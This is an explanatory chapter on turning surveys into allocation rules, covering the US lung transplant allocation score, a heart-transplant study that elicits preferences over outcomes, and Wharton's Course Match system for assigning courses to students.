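A designer who asks each question once has in effect chosen the first row. One who gives more weight to recent answers assumes that people learn as they go, and one who allows for random errors assumes that their answers are noisy. Each assumption can hold for only some of the people in the same survey.

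The considered answer seems to be the best one to use when a life is at stake, because only it takes the person's reasons into account. This could mean showing people the pairs on which they contradicted themselves and asking which answer they stand by, or whether they would rather leave the choice to chance. The Pittsburgh researchers did something similar when they went through each participant's disagreements with two models of that participant's views.

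This approach also has limits. People may pick an answer to appear consistent, and someone who changed their mind once during an interview may do so again the following week. Giving stable answers also doesn't mean that someone has reflected on them. At the end of the larger survey, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the most stable answers tended to claim that they had used more features than their choices showed. The difference was small and did not appear in two other comparisons of the same kind, but it is a reason not to assume that these participants understand their own judgments best.

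Interviewing every respondent about every contradiction would be expensive and often wouldn't change the result. In the kidney exchange, only the order of the patients matters, so researchers could save the follow-up questions for pairs of patients on which the group is almost evenly split.

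## Setting priorities for organ waiting lists in the United States

People's stated priorities played a larger part in the United States' allocation of lungs from deceased donors than in the kidney exchange, where survey answers only broke ties. For lungs, these priorities helped set the formula that ranks every patient on the waiting list. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national allocation rules, launched this formula on 9 March 2023. It planned similar formulas for kidneys and hearts, but that work stopped in 2025. A team working on heart transplants has argued that the surveys behind such formulas ask the wrong kind of question.

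### How the lung score works

The earlier rules sorted patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as a circle around the donor's hospital. Someone just outside the circle could lose a lung to a less urgent patient just inside it. Continuous distribution replaces the classes with a composite allocation score, the sum of a patient's points on several attributes. Patients with the highest scores get the first offers. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the points in the original score and in a revised version that took effect in May 2026.

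| Attribute | Maximum points, 2023 | Maximum points, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.17 |
| Age under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Past living organ donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor's hospital) | 10 | 15 |

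A rating scale turns each patient's data into a share of these points. In the 2023 score, the scale for urgency was

points = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

where d is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant. A patient who can expect half the year gets 4.2 points, and one who can expect a tenth of it gets 17.8. A straight-line scale would give them 12.5 and 22.5. The scale therefore keeps most of the points for people close to death, and nobody could tell this from the weight of 25 alone.

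### Turning comparisons into weights

The network's contractors first estimated how much weight the old rules had given to different factors. UNOS, the nonprofit that ran the network's operations, describes how the contractors did this by fitting a model to thousands of past match lists. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that distance had 81% of the weight. But this figure comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over a realistic range, distance still had the most weight, but far less than 81%.

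OPTN then surveyed the transplant community through an online exercise, which 196 people completed between August and October 2020. Of these, 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were in the patient group, which included recipients and their families. Participants answered 15 questions comparing six attributes in pairs and one comparing two kinds of placement efficiency. For each pair, they chose the more important attribute and rated the difference in importance from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). They took eight minutes on average, or about 30 seconds per question.

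The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, turns such ratings into weights. Suppose a participant considers urgency 3 times as important as survival after the transplant, survival 3 times as important as distance, and urgency 5 times as important as distance. Each row of the table compares one attribute with the others. To get the weights, we multiply the three ratings in each row, take the cube root, and scale the results to add up to 100%.

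| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Cube root of product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 63.7% |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 25.8% |
| Distance | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 10.5% |

Saaty's own method uses the principal eigenvector of the table, which gives the same weights when there are three attributes.

These answers conflict slightly, since 3 × 3 is 9 and the participant said 5. The consistency check measures the conflict with the table's largest eigenvalue, λ, which equals the number of attributes, n, if the answers fit together perfectly. Here λ is 3.039, so

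consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1) = 0.039 / 2 ≈ 0.019

Dividing this by 0.58, the average index for random answers about three attributes, gives a consistency ratio of 0.03. By Saaty's rule of thumb, a ratio of up to 0.10 is acceptable. If the participant had called urgency and distance equally important, the ratio would have been 0.48, which would be a good reason to ask them to review their answers.

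The check detects contradictory answers but doesn't show whether participants understood the questions. One participant who strongly favoured urgency wrote, "I don't exactly understand the priority to survive the 1st year." Another objected to choosing between urgency and survival, arguing that what matters is how much longer a patient lives with a transplant than without one. Both could easily have passed the check. The questions also didn't specify the range of values to consider. Whether urgency matters more than distance depends on whether the distance is 50 miles or 4,000, and participants may have had different distances in mind.

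### From the survey to the score

The lung committee, whose members are mostly specialists, also did the exercise. The table compares the results with the score that OPTN adopted. Alcorn's table lists the committee's weight on biology as 10%, but the committee's total for equity implies 19%, which also makes the column add up to 100%.

| Attribute | Old rules (estimated) | Committee, 2020 | Community, 2020 | Score, 2023 |
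|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% |
| Age group | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Biology | 5% | 19% | 18% | 15% |
| Past living donor | none | 9% | 11% | 5% |
| Distance | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

The community column gives equal weight to each of six groups so that hospital professionals don't dominate. Hospital professionals and patients make up three-quarters of the participants but have a third of the influence, and the other four groups, about 49 people, have the rest. The weighting matters because the groups disagreed. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, put past living donors first, while every other group put them last or second to last. Only the hospital professionals put urgency first. When participants divided 100% between urgency and survival, the general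 public gave survival 64%, while the old formula gave it 33%.

The committee received these results in mid-October 2020, and OPTN (2020) describes a meeting six days later at which members prepared to repeat the exercise themselves. Valapour and colleagues then simulated several versions of the score in 2022, and transplant rates rose most when distance had 10% of the weight and urgency and survival had equal shares. The adopted score has both features. Its weight on survival is higher than either the committee or the community had given in 2020, so the survey seems to have narrowed the options but not determined the final weights.

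### What happened after the launch

In the first year, the transplant rate rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting, according to *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution* from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN. Removals from the list because of death or severe illness fell by 29%, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. At 18 months, HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* showed no change in six-month survival after a transplant. These are before-and-after comparisons, and SRTR, the national transplant registry, reports that the supply of donor lungs also grew substantially, so some of the improvement would probably have come without the new score.

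Some patients gained less than others. Patients of any blood type can receive a lung from a type O donor, but type O patients can receive only type O lungs. OPTN raised the priority of type O patients in September 2023, but about 14.5% of type O lungs still went to other patients, according to minutes of the lung committee's May 2025 meeting (OPTN, 2025). The committee also heard that patients with diseases of the lung's blood vessels were more likely to die or become too sick for a transplant, even after their doctors had obtained extra points for them. The formula may understate how urgent their condition is, and it would repeat that error with every donor.

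The larger problem was that procurement organisations often skipped the ranking. About 15% of lungs in 2024 went to someone out of sequence, and HRSA found that the practice had increased after the launch. One reason may be that following the ranking takes too long. The score places patients from many different hospitals near the top of the list, and each hospital has an hour for its first reply and then 30 minutes for each patient. A committee member calculated that going through the top 20 patients could take at least 11 hours, during which the lungs would deteriorate. Even a ranking that perfectly reflected everyone's priorities would fail if procurement organisations could not follow it.

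In November 2025, the committee reviewed simulations of three ways to favour nearby patients. The option with the mildest effect on children raised the weight on distance to 15%. In the simulations, it reduced the median number of hospitals among the top 25 patients from 16 to 14 and the distance lungs travelled by about 100 nautical miles. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the shortest patients, who already had the lowest transplant rates, might lose a little more. Twelve members voted to change nothing while they watched the data, because out-of-sequence placements were already falling (OPTN, 2025). Asked for a fallback, nine chose the 15% option and three abstained. Three days later, the Board adopted it as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025).

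The step from 10% to 15% sounds modest, but the Board also adopted a steeper rating scale. OPTN's formulas give these points:

| Distance from donor | 2023 score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 nautical miles | 8.4 | 12.75 |
| 1,000 nautical miles | 7.2 | 3.75 |
| Difference | 1.3 | 9.0 |

Suppose a type O lung could go to either of two patients who differ only in blood type and distance. The first has type O blood and is 1,000 nautical miles away, and the second has type AB blood and is 400 nautical miles away. In the 2023 score, the first patient got 5 extra points for blood type and so led by 3.7 points. In the revised score, blood type is worth 4.72 points, and the second patient leads by 4.3 points.

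No survey supported this change, and in 2020 the community had ranked placement efficiency last. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) objects that the Board overrode its own experts and invited public comment only afterwards. On the other side, a hospital in an area with few donors commented on HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that its average distance to the donor had grown from 185 to 681 miles under the score. The change lapses after twelve months unless the Board makes it permanent. Its effect will be hard to isolate because out-of-sequence placements had already fallen, although the monitoring plan treats August 2025 to May 2026 as a separate period.

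### Kidneys and hearts are on hold

The waiting lists for kidneys and hearts still use the older, class-based systems. The kidney project ran its own comparison exercise, which Larkin (2022) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*. OPTN last updated its kidney plans in winter 2025. The heart committee had been working on a score since August 2022. In July 2025, HRSA paused all new work on continuous distribution until OPTN had dealt with out-of-sequence placements, as the agency explains in *Modernization in Action* (2025).

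In the September 2025 memo *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, HRSA's transplant chief made restarting conditional on a plan to correct the problem in lungs and a plan to monitor the next organ (Lynch, 2025). Board members discussed lifting the pause in November 2025, but a composite score for hearts was still under consideration in October 2026.

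The heart committee protested because its patients are especially likely to die while waiting and the current system has known faults. Doctors can ask for an exception when the standard criteria seem to understate a patient's urgency. OPTN (2025) reports that over 60% of adult patients in the most urgent class, and over half of those in the second most urgent, are there by exception.

### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

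Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that asking people about patients or their attributes confuses means with ends. For example, someone who wants donated hearts to add as many years of life as possible would have to decide how much weight to give urgency. If the weight is too low, people who would have gained decades die waiting, and if it is too high, hearts go to patients too sick to live long with them. Survey participants can't work out the best weight, because it depends on who is waiting and how many hearts arrive, but a simulation can estimate it. The team therefore asks people which results they want from the whole system and uses an optimisation program to find a policy that produces them.

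The lung score supports this argument, since even specialists needed simulations to see how a new weight on distance would change outcomes. It also shows that the contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the lung committee judged simulated outcomes before recommending anything, though it did not turn its judgments into a formula.

Some views about patients are not means to anything, however. A person may believe that past living donors have earned priority, even if giving it to them improves no total. The lung exercise included past donors and children, and its participants ranked children first. Neither group has a measure of its own among the six outcomes in the heart study:

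| Outcome | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of listed patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match (type O blood or many antibodies) | 0.10 | 0.16 |
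| Average distance a heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each question shows two hypothetical national outcomes, A and B, as rates and as yearly numbers. In one example, B has 692 fewer waiting-list deaths a year than A and 0.7 more years of life per heart, but 55 fewer patients from disadvantaged communities get a transplant. Participants pick A, B or "too close to call".

### Finding six weights in about 40 questions

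The method assumes a linear utility, the weighted sum from the courtyard example, with six weights that add up to 1. It needs an assumption of this kind because Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if it assumed only that more of a good thing is never worse, the information needed to find the best outcome for just two people could grow exponentially with the number of measures.

The first phase works like guessing a number by halving the range. The program tracks all the weights that fit the answers so far and takes a central set as its best guess. It then constructs two outcomes that would be equally good under that guess but differ where the weights are least certain. Choosing either one rules out a large part of the remaining weights. This narrows the range quickly, but it can stall, and nobody can predict how many questions it will need. The phase ends after at most 30 questions.

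The second phase starts from a fine grid of millions of outcomes and discards those that the earlier answers have ruled out as the person's favourite. The program takes a small random sample of the rest and asks the person for comparisons until it can put the sample in order. This order also rules out many outcomes outside the sample. Each round removes at least half of the candidates on average, and the rounds continue until few enough remain for a direct search to find the favourite. The favourite reveals the person's weights because, if we think of outcomes as arrows of equal length, a person with a linear utility likes best the arrow that points in the same direction as their weights.

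If a person answers without error, the final weights are guaranteed to lie within a chosen distance ε of the true ones, when both are arrows of length 1. The study used ε = 0.05, an angle of about 3°. With d measures and T questions in the first phase, the expected number of questions is at most on the order of

d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)) + T

so it grows a little faster than the square of the number of measures, but only slowly with precision. No method can need fewer than the order of d log(1/ε).

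The guarantee does not cover the errors that real people make, as the repeated kidney surveys showed they do. In the noisiest simulations, the distance from the true weights stayed below 0.35, an angle of up to 20°. This error was still about 30% lower than that of a rival algorithm that needs a similar number of questions.

### How well the weights predicted new answers

The team shared its survey with members of academic communities, and 26 people finished it. They answered an average of 39.8 questions, ranging from 17 to 74, and then ten new random ones for testing. On average, each person's fitted weights predicted 75.8% of their test answers exactly. With so few participants, the true average could plausibly be from 69% to 82%.

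Zilberstein and colleagues also report accuracy with a tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.05, a prediction counts as correct even if the model scores the wrong option higher, as long as the two scores differ by no more than 0.05.

| Tolerance | All test answers | Without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

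The rise shows that most of the errors were on close questions, where people are likely to waver. But the exact figure is the better guide to how well the weights represent a person, because accuracy can only go up as the tolerance grows, and a tolerance of 0.1 is lenient. If the test questions were spread evenly over the possible outcomes, a rough calculation suggests that someone flipping a coin would score around 70% at that tolerance.

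Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in writing. The team gave each participant's explanations and earlier answers to three language models, two of them small, and had them predict that participant's answers to the same test questions. The linear model predicted 82.3% of this group's answers correctly. The language models got between 64.6% and 73.1%, and up to 79.2% when also given the fitted weights. A hybrid that used a language model only for the close questions got at most 77.7%.

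The written reasons didn't improve the predictions, which is some support for the linear form. But the evidence is weak, because 79.2% and 82.3% are only four answers apart out of 130. The language models also had to learn from questions that an algorithm had chosen for estimating linear weights. Other questions might have revealed a threshold or an exception that a linear score can't express.

### What 0.66, 0.92 and 0.95 mean

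The team averaged the 26 sets of weights and used the averages to design a policy for allocating hearts. A program given full data on later events worked out the best possible allocation for January to March 2019. A neural network then learned to imitate the program's decisions without that data. The researchers tested the network in a simulator with real patient and donor data from April to December 2019. They compared it with the existing US rules, a greedy policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years from it, and the best allocation possible in hindsight.

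| | Existing rules | Greedy | Optimised | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
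| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility under the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Competitive ratio | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The competitive ratio divides a policy's utility by the best utility possible in hindsight, so the optimised policy gets 0.441 / 0.466 = 0.95. Not knowing the future lowers its utility by only about 5%, which is an impressive result for the optimisation method. But the ratio is not evidence that the policy reflects human values, because the same average weights were used both to optimise the policy and to score it. Even if the 26 participants had misread every question, the team could still have trained a policy on the resulting weights and given it a high score. The existing rules would be expected to score lower because they were never designed to maximise this utility.

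The percentages also depend on where the utility scale starts. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the table would not change anyone's preferences, but it would change the three ratios to 0.84, 0.96 and 0.97. The ratio of 0.66 therefore does not mean that the current system delivers two-thirds of what people want.

The individual outcomes make a better case for change. The optimised policy beats the existing rules on five of the six measures, although the gain in survival on the list is tiny. Only someone who cared a great deal about distance would prefer the existing rules, so this comparison hardly depends on whose weights we use. But the years of life are predictions from a simulator, which can't show how hospitals would respond to a new policy. Lung placements changed in ways that few had planned for, and heart doctors already make heavy use of exceptions.

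The survey matters much more in choosing between the optimised and greedy policies. The greedy policy needs no survey, yet it achieves 92% of the improvement in utility over the existing rules. Compared with the greedy policy, the optimised policy gives up about a tenth of a year of life per heart and a few transplants, but it raises the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for disadvantaged communities and by 3.3 for patients who are hard to match. Whether that is a good trade depends on the weights for fairness, so surveying different people could change which policy is preferred.

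Academics may not weigh these outcomes as patients, families or transplant staff would. The 26 participants don't necessarily represent large US heart transplant centres, although Zilberstein and colleagues point out that there are about as many centres as participants. The team also removed everyone who stopped early, after 8.3 questions on average. Some may have been busy, but others may have found the questions confusing or refused to trade deaths against fairness, and the average weights leave out their views. Among those who finished, the weights for patients who are hard to match varied widely (mean 0.10, standard deviation 0.16), probably because a few people cared a lot about this measure and most cared little. Averaging gives that minority a small influence on every decision, which carries the risks seen in the self-driving car model.

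A more independent test would be to show patients, families and transplant staff the first six rows of the table, without the policies' names, and ask them which column they would choose. If they rejected the optimised policy despite its higher score, that would reveal a fault in the weights that cannot be found from any competitive ratio.

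## Checking students' reports in university course allocation

Nobody asked the participants in the heart study whether they liked the policy built from their weights. Asking is easier in course allocation, because each student gets their own schedule and can say whether they would have preferred another. Researchers used such comparisons when Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, was considering a new system called Course Match.

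*Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem at Wharton, which has about 1,700 students and offers up to 350 courses a semester. Most students want four or five courses, and the value of one course can depend on which others come with it. Popular courses have too few seats, and the school does not sell seats for money. If students picked whole schedules in random order, the last students to pick would get the leftovers. Wharton used to auction seats for points. Unspent points are worthless after graduation, so students had to guess how others would bid, and those who guessed badly could end up with plenty of points and no courses.

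### Equal budgets of play money

Course Match uses approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, a method that the economist Eric Budish proposed in 2011. Students report their preferences and receive nearly equal budgets of play money. A computer then looks for course prices at which every student gets the best schedule they can afford, no course is overfull, and only courses with a price of zero have empty seats.

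In an invented example, Mia and Noah each need two of four courses, and each course has one seat. They value the courses identically. Mia's budget is 1,010 and Noah's is 1,000.

| Course | Value to each student | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 90 | 950 |
| Venture capital | 80 | 900 |
| Statistics | 30 | 105 |
| Ethics | 10 | 0 |

Mia's best affordable schedule is venture capital and statistics, which costs 1,005 and is worth 110 to her. Noah's budget is 5 too small for that, so he gets negotiation and ethics, worth 100 to him. If they had drawn lots for first pick, the winner would have taken the two best courses, worth 170, and left the other with courses worth 40. *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* (2013) attributes the method's fairness to people who miss out on a sought-after item having more left to spend on others. The budgets differ slightly to break ties, because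 with equal budgets Mia and Noah would want the same schedule at any prices.

Noah slightly envies Mia, but he would stop if she lost either of her courses. Budish proved that any envy between students with nearly equal budgets disappears if we remove one course from the envied schedule. The allocation is also approximately efficient, meaning that no student could do better without another doing worse. However, both guarantees concern the preferences that students report. If Noah's form were wrong, his schedule could be fair according to the form and still leave him with courses he did not want. Wharton also deliberately gives second-year students larger budgets than first-years.

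Prices that clear the market exactly may not exist. With 300 courses and up to eight courses per student, the theory allows errors as large as two seats in every course. Course Match therefore raises prices until no course is overfull, then lets students spend up to 10% more than their budgets on seats that are still empty. In spring 2014, the seats left empty in courses with a positive price made up 0.07% of the total value of all seats.

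Honest reporting is harder to guarantee. Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, cite proofs that only dictatorships, such as letting students choose whole schedules in a fixed order, are both fully efficient and strategyproof in this setting. Course Match aims for a weaker property that Azevedo and Budish (2017) define in *Strategy-Proofness in the Large*. It requires that, in a large enough market, honesty is approximately the best policy for anyone whose report does not affect prices. Mia could shift prices in a market of two, but one student among 1,700 rarely can. At fixed prices, an honest report gets the student the best schedule they can afford, so a false report can't get them a better one.

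### What the form can express

In theory, each student ranks every possible schedule, but at Wharton there may be hundreds of millions. Students instead give each course a value from 0 to 100, and they can add an adjustment from −200 to 200 for any pair of courses. For full-credit courses, the value of a schedule S is

u(S) = (sum of the values of the courses in S) + (sum of the adjustments for pairs in S)

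Suppose a student gives entrepreneurship 80 and venture capital 70, but thinks the courses overlap and enters an adjustment of −60 for the pair. The pair is then worth 90, only 10 more than entrepreneurship alone.

Some simple preferences take a lot of work to enter. To ask for at most one of five courses, a student needs ten negative adjustments, one for each pair. The form cannot express preferences that depend on the whole schedule, such as having at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday or no long gaps between classes. The designers considered allowing adjustments for three or more courses but decided that this would make the form too complicated.

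Columbia Business School and the University of Toronto use a simpler form, according to Soumalias and colleagues. Students sort cources into four priority groups, rank them within each group, and list pairs of courses they don't want together. A formula then turns the rankings into numbers. Students no longer have to put numbers on their preferences, but the formula determines whether one favourite course is worth two moderately good ones.

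### 132 students compare whole schedules

In *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, Budish and Kessler (2016) tested the form on 132 Wharton students in late 2011. In eight lab sessions, students competed for seats in 25 real courses from the coming semester, once through the old auction and once through the new method. They had ten minutes to fill in the form.

Each student then chose the better of two complete schedules in up to 19 comparisons. Some compared the student's schedule from the new method with the one from the auction. Others compared the student's own schedule with a classmate's, or with the one they would have received with a budget 10% or 30% larger or smaller. Budish and Kessler treated these choices as the students' true preferences, because choosing between two schedules is much easier than filling in the form.

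The form correctly predicted 84.4% of the 1,661 choices. The other 15.6% contradicted it, but contradictions were much rarer when students had a strong preference. The table gives the contradiction rate for each strength of preference, calculated from the published totals.

| Student's stated preference | Comparisons | Contradicted by the form |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 261 | 33% |
| Ordinary | 665 | 17% |
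| Strong | 735 | 8% |

About three-quarters of the students had at least one contradiction, but most contradictions were small. The median gap between the two schedules was 38 points on the form's scale, or about 13% of the value of the schedule that the form wrongly ranked higher. Gaps of more than 100 points occurred in only 2.4% of all comparisons.

Some of these contradictions probably came from inconsistency in students' choices rather than from the form. Students who had received different schedules from the two methods compared them twice, at the start and end of the questions, and 17 of these 115 students changed their answer. If all students were equally inconsistent, each answer would differ from the student's usual one about 8% of the time. By the same calculation as for the kidney surveys, the form would then predict students' usual choices about 91% of the time. This estimate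 is rough because that pair may have been harder or easier to compare than the others. Nothing in the lab affected real schedules, so students may also have taken less care with both the form and the comparisons than in practice.

Students had particular trouble reporting how much they valued each course. Suppose one schedule contains a student's 1st, 3rd, 5th, 7th and 9th favourite courses and another contains the 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th. Without adjustments, the first is better whatever the exact values. But if one contains the 1st, 2nd, 8th, 9th and 10th and the other the 3rd to 7th, the better schedule depends on the exact values. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more common in comparisons of this second kind, although the schedules in them were probably also closer in value.

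The limits of the form also mattered, though the evidence for this is weaker. Contradictions were 6 percentage points more common when only the schedule that the form ranked lower had classes spread over the week or few gaps. The median student entered none of the adjustments that the form allowed.

### What the errors did to fairness and efficiency

Budish and Kessler compared the new method with the auction twice, first by trusting the forms and then by using the students' direct choices.

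| Number of students who | According to the forms | According to direct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred their schedule from the new method | 79 | 56 |
| Preferred their schedule from the auction | 35 | 42 |
| Received the same schedule from both | 17 | 17 |
| Had no clear preference | 1 | 17 |
| Envied fewer classmates under the new method | 35 | 40 |
| Envied fewer classmates under the auction | 4 | 23 |
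| Envied nobody under either | 93 | 65 |
| Envied equally many under both | 0 | 4 |

The new method did better on both measures, but its lead was much smaller when students judged the schedules themselves. A lead of 56 to 42 could easily be chance (one-sided p = 0.094). The result by session is stronger, since the new method won six of the eight sessions and tied the other two. Its advantage on envy was statistically significant among individual students (p = 0.022) but not by session.

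The forms also understated envy. Based on their direct choices, 67 students envied a classmate under at least one of the methods, but the forms implied that only 39 did.

The new method scores well on the forms partly because the forms were used both to choose the schedules and to score them, just as the average weights were used for both choosing and scoring in the heart study. Budish and Kessler therefore treat the forms' result as an upper limit on what better reporting could achieve. The students' own choices provide a separate test.

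Wharton adopted the method in 2013 and acted on several of the findings. It trained students to think about the sizes of their values and showed them a longer list of the schedules that ranked highest on their form. It also began publishing the prices, because students in the lab had found the method opaque.

### A few questions to correct the form

Soumalias and colleagues propose correcting each student's form with a few comparisons. After the student fills in the form, a program trains a separate neural network to predict how that student would value any schedule. The program then estimates course prices, asks the student to compare affordable schedules that the network rates highly, and retrains the network on the answers. The final allocation uses the networks instead of the forms. Students can skip the questions or go back to their original form.

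In the worked example, a student wants two of four courses and can afford any pair except courses 1 and 2. The example uses a simple linear model in place of the neural network.

| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Best affordable pair | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
| Student's form | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
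| After choosing 1 and 4 over 2 and 4 | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
| After choosing 1 and 3 over 1 and 4 | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

Two answers are enough to find the best schedule among those the student can afford. Most of the model's values are still wrong at that point, but the model only has to rank that schedule above the other affordable ones.

To get the most from each answer, the program keeps a sorted list of the schedules the student has compared. It places each new schedule by asking the student to compare it with one near the middle of the list, then with one near the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Sorting ten schedules this way takes at most 25 answers and shows which schedule the student prefers in each of the 45 pairs.

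The team tested this in simulations with 25 courses and 100 students per run. The simulated students made mistakes on the form at about the rate seen in Budish and Kessler's lab. The table shows utility as a percentage of what the average student would get if Course Match had everyone's full preferences.

| Method | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Students choose whole schedules in random order | 76.5 | 30.3 |
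| Course Match with mistakes on the form | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| The same, plus 10 random questions | 79.9 | 42.2 |
| The same, plus 10 chosen questions | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| The same, plus 20 chosen questions | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Course Match with no mistakes on the form | 98.8 | 72.7 |

In this simulation, the average student loses far more from mistakes on the form than from choosing in random order instead of using Course Match. The last row also shows that the form's limits hardly matter if students fill it in perfectly. But that result depends on how the team generated the preferences, and it may not hold for students who care about how their classes are spread across the week.

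These gains are simulated, and real ones would probably be smaller. The simulation counts every contradiction in the lab as a mistake on the form, although some probably came from unsteady choices. Wharton's students also now have more time, training and motivation than the lab participants did. The main results assume that students answer every comparison correctly, but the advantage remained large in a test where they often answered wrongly. Even in the simulation, when one student answered ten questions and nobody else answered any, that student got a schedule they liked less than the one from their original form about 10% of the time.

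In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the student writes one description of their preferences, and a language model uses it to answer the comparisons for them. In simulations, the value of the schedules rose by 19.3%, compared with 14.2% when the simulated students answered 20 questions themselves. However, another language model had written the descriptions from the simulated students' true values. Real students might forget to mention what matters to them, just as they do on the form. Every course also had unlimited seats, so the test measured how well the system learns preferences but not how it would divide scarce places.

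### Results since the launch

The evidence from real students concerns the whole system, not the accuracy of their forms. Budish and colleagues compared the last year of the auction with the first year of Course Match:

| | Auction, 2012–13 | Course Match, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-year students with none of the 20 most expensive courses (fall) | 32% | 13% |
| Second-year students with three or more of them (fall) | 5% | 0% |
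| Satisfied with their schedule | 45% | 64% |
| Agreed that the system was fair | 28% | 65% |
| Rated the system effective | 24% | 53% |

Expensive courses would be spread more evenly under almost any system that gives students similar budgets and stops them from saving up points. The survey results are more informative, but they are compared with the auction's last year, when its ratings were unusually low. In 2010, 43% of students had rated the auction effective. Budish and colleagues take the higher satisfaction as indirect evidence that students could report their preferences well. This evidence is weak because lab results had already shown that students could prefer the new method despite making many mistakes on the form.

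Later work tested whether students could gain by lying. In *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) developed a much faster way to find prices, which let them rerun real allocations with altered reports. They found few or no profitable lies at two of three schools, but a simple one at the third.

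The lie exploited a rule that no student should envy anyone with a lower place in the random tie-breaking order. The new program must follow this rule when it makes small changes to budgets so that every seat is allocated correctly. A student could pretend to dislike an unpopular course that was free anyway. They would still get the course, but their schedule would look worse than a classmate's, so the rule could work in their favour. After the researchers changed the rule to leave free courses out of the comparison, profitable lies became much harder to find.

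This is useful evidence, but the search covered only simple changes to the values of individual courses. It also treated the submitted forms as the students' true preferences. Two of the researchers, including Budish, are founding directors of Cognomos, the company that sells the system. A version of the faster program is now in commercial use.

Wharton still uses Course Match. Its *Course Match* web page lists 18 August 2026 as the release date for fall schedules, followed by a period for adding and dropping courses. On the spring 2026 version of the page, Wharton tells students to look at the schedules their form would produce and to adjust their preferences if they see a choice they would not want. This is a simple form of endorsement that happens before the allocation, while students can still correct the form.

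Some rules are still easy to get wrong. Wharton's *Fall 2026 Course Match Newsletter* (2026) warns about two linked courses, one of which students must take before or alongside the other. Students who want to take both at once must enter values for both, but they may still get only one. If they don't get the required course, the school drops them from the dependent one. A student who thought of it could reduce this risk by giving the dependent course a low value and adding a large positive adjustment for the pair.

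Outsiders cannot easily check how accurate the forms are now. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (Bissias, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) notes that Course Match is a commercial product without large-scale public data, and that Wharton encourages students to study a 12-page manual. Bissias, Cousins and colleagues published a survey of computer science students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, with 700 usable responses. Students rated single courses from 1 to 7 or marked them as required, but could not rate combinations. This form is much easier for undergraduates, but the results can't show how much it leaves out because the survey did not ask students to compare whole schedules.

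### What students can judge for themselves

In a public vote, someone may dislike the result because the model of their preferences was wrong or because other people outvoted them. Course Match lets us separate these causes. Once the prices are final, there is a fixed list of schedules each student could have afforded, and the system is supposed to give them their favourite. If a student would rather have another schedule on that list, either their form misstated their preferences or they have since changed their mind. If the only schedules they would rather have are ones they could not afford, the form may be accurate and the problem is the shortage of seats.

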